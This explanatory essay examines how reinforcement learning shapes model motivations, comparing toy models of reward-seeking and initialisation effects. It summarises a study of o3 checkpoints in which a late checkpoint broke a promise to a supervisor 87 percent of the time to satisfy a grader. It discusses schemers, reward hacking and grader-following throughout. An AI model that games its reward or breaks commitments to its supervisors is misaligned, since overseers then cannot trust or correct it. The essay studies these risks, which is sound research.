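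The motivations a model learns depend on more than how well they fit training. *The behavioral selection model* compares this fit to evidence in Bayesian inference, where the result also depends on the prior. Here the prior includes pretraining, the simplicity of each motivation, how much reasoning it requires, and how prominent the developers have made the intended motivation. Schemers are favoured because there are many possible long-term goals, but they also spend extra effort working out why they should earn reward. Many current models finish training without learning hacks that would have earned reward, because they never sampled them. A model that gets caught using a crude hack early on may also never try a subtler version that would have worked. The paper acknowledges that its framework is of little use if what a model happens to try, and when, matters a great deal.

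Varied training can favour general motivations over kludges, which are collections of narrow drives. When a kludge meets a new kind of environment, it may have no drive that fits. If a more general motivation already points to the rewarded action, training strengthens that motivation instead. A fitness-seeker, for example, only has to work out what would earn reward in the new environment. However, the kinds of reward must vary, not just the tasks. Developers might use thousands of programming problems but only two or three ways of scoring them, and then two or three narrow drives would be enough.

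### A toy model in which variety favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this intuition into mathematics. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward in an environment is then

J = p · s_R + (1 − p) · s_L

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s_R is the average reward of such attempts, and s_L is the average reward of the others. The post calls s_L the "local skill", because it comes from habits that may work only in one environment. Differentiating J gives the direction in which training pushes each quantity. On a log-odds scale, the pushes are

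on p: p · (1 − p) · (s_R − s_L)

on s_L: (1 − p) · s_L · (1 − s_L)

Reward-seeking grows only while it earns more than the local skill, and it grows slowly while it is rare. If p = 0.01, s_R = 0.8 and s_L = 0.4, the push on reward-seeking is about 0.004 and the push on the local skill is about 0.24, roughly 60 times as large. With one environment and equal learning speeds, the local skill comes to earn as much as reward-seeking long before reward-seeking becomes common.

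If there are many environments, and the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all, every environment pushes p in the same direction, but each local skill is trained in only one. With 60 environments, the two initial pushes are equal. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at 0.001, it takes 600 environments to make them equal. In the post's simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win also rises as its starting probability falls, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. The result also holds in simulations with uneven transfer, where similar environments share more than dissimilar ones.

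This conclusion holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills. The advantage is plausible when the grader is easy to predict and the task is hard, but less so when predicting the grader requires solving the task anyway. A mouse that reasons "the reward comes from the cheese, so I should find the cheese" still has to find it, and the extra reasoning gains it nothing. A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly objects that the model leaves out the training needed to learn reward-seeking. If reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, improving that skill directly might work better.

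Transfer can also favour motivations other than reward-seeking. The same commenter notes that arithmetic is useful in many environments, and so is careful reasoning about what a user wants. "Do what the instructions ask" could therefore benefit from variety in the same way as "do what the grader rewards". The toy model treats everything except reward-seeking as local skill, so it can't compare these two general motivations. If both transferred equally well and the reward were correct, the equation would give no reason to expect the agent to learn one over the other.

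The post describes several of its other assumptions as unrealistic, namely that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that both kinds can eventually reach perfect reward, and that improving at one kind doesn't improve the other. If local skills also helped the reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would come to dominate more easily. The post proposes testing the equations on small language models by giving them known advantages from reward-seeking and then training them on one environment or several. It reports no such experiments, so the claim about variety remains a hypothesis.

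### A toy model in which the starting point decides

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) considers a simpler case in which two behaviours earn exactly the same reward. The model chooses among a few behaviours, and each one's adjustable score changes in proportion to

p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the behaviour's probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the current average reward. Two equally rewarded behaviours have the same second factor, so the one that is already more common grows faster. Suppose a model completes its task for the intended reason in 6 percent of attempts and for the sake of reward in 4 percent, and fails in the other 90 percent. By the time it succeeds 99 percent of the time, following this rule exactly, the shares are about 91 and 8 percent. If the starting shares were swapped, so would the final ones be, and the curve of average reward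 would look identical.

Real training estimates these changes from a limited number of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely behaviours drifted towards one or the other depending on what they sampled first. The runs differed less with larger batches and smaller steps. This variation between runs resembles the differences between random seeds in the yellow-line experiments.

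A head start for the intended goal can decide which behaviour the model learns when both earn the same reward, but if the reward is flawed and a hack earns more, it only delays the switch to the hack. In another simulation, honest attempts earned 0.8 on average, because the model couldn't solve every task, while a hack always earned 1. When the hack started out rare enough, the model first learned to work honestly, but with enough further training it switched to the hack.

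*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) makes a distinction that fits this result, between the actions a model explores during training and the motivations it explores for taking them. A model could try every relevant action while acting from the same motivation nearly every time. K, like the other coverage measures, counts only the actions. To predict how a tie between motivations will end, a designer would also need to know how often the model acts on each one at the start, which a record of states and actions doesn't show.

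Geodesic's model has only one task, so it can't show whether variety helps reward-seeking. It also assumes a particular way of calculating probabilities, and Geodesic doesn't present it as proof about language models. Still, the two toy models give designers different reasons to worry. In *Physics of RL*, enough variety can overcome a very low starting probability, while in Geodesic's model, a motivation that starts out rare stays rare relative to an equally rewarded competitor.

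### Where the two sides expect different results

Both sides can accept that levels weaken proxies such as the corner when they distinguish them from the intended goal. They disagree about what replaces the proxy in a system that understands its own training. One side argues that a wide range of distinguishing situations makes the intended goal the simplest explanation of what earns reward. The other argues that the same range makes "find out what earns reward and do it" more useful than any goal about the task. These views predict different results in several situations.

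| Situation | If distinguishing situations teach the intended goal | If varied training favours reward |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of training environment, same total training | The model follows its developers' wishes at least as often | The model follows the grader more often |
| The model learns that the grader and the developers want different things | It does what the developers want | It does what the grader rewards |
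| A shortcut to reward becomes available late in training | The model leaves it alone | The model tries it and then uses it regularly |

Højmark and colleagues tested the second situation. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is probably acting on its beliefs about reward. The contrast matters because a model that read only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing.

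They applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average between the early and late checkpoints, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

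This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, and it weakens the claim that reward will remain a minor concern for trained agents. But the checkpoints differed in how much training they had, and nobody varied the number of environments, so the result doesn't test the prediction about variety. The increase was also smaller and less certain in two of the four main evaluations. It might have occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations and found none sufficient.

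The third situation is closest to Turner's robot and its button. The experiments on reward hacking don't show what happens in this case, because the shortcut was usually available from the start. A fair test would first establish that the model had the intended goal, since a model that had been pursuing reward all along would take the shortcut too. It would also have to record whether the model ever tried the shortcut, because a model that never samples it gives the same result as one that has learned about it but doesn't take it.

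Removing the grader gives results that are hard to interpret, because a reward-seeker could behave differently once nobody is scoring it, or carry on as before in case it is still in training. A high score on the contrastive test doesn't show whether a model is a fitness-seeker or a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect some other goal.
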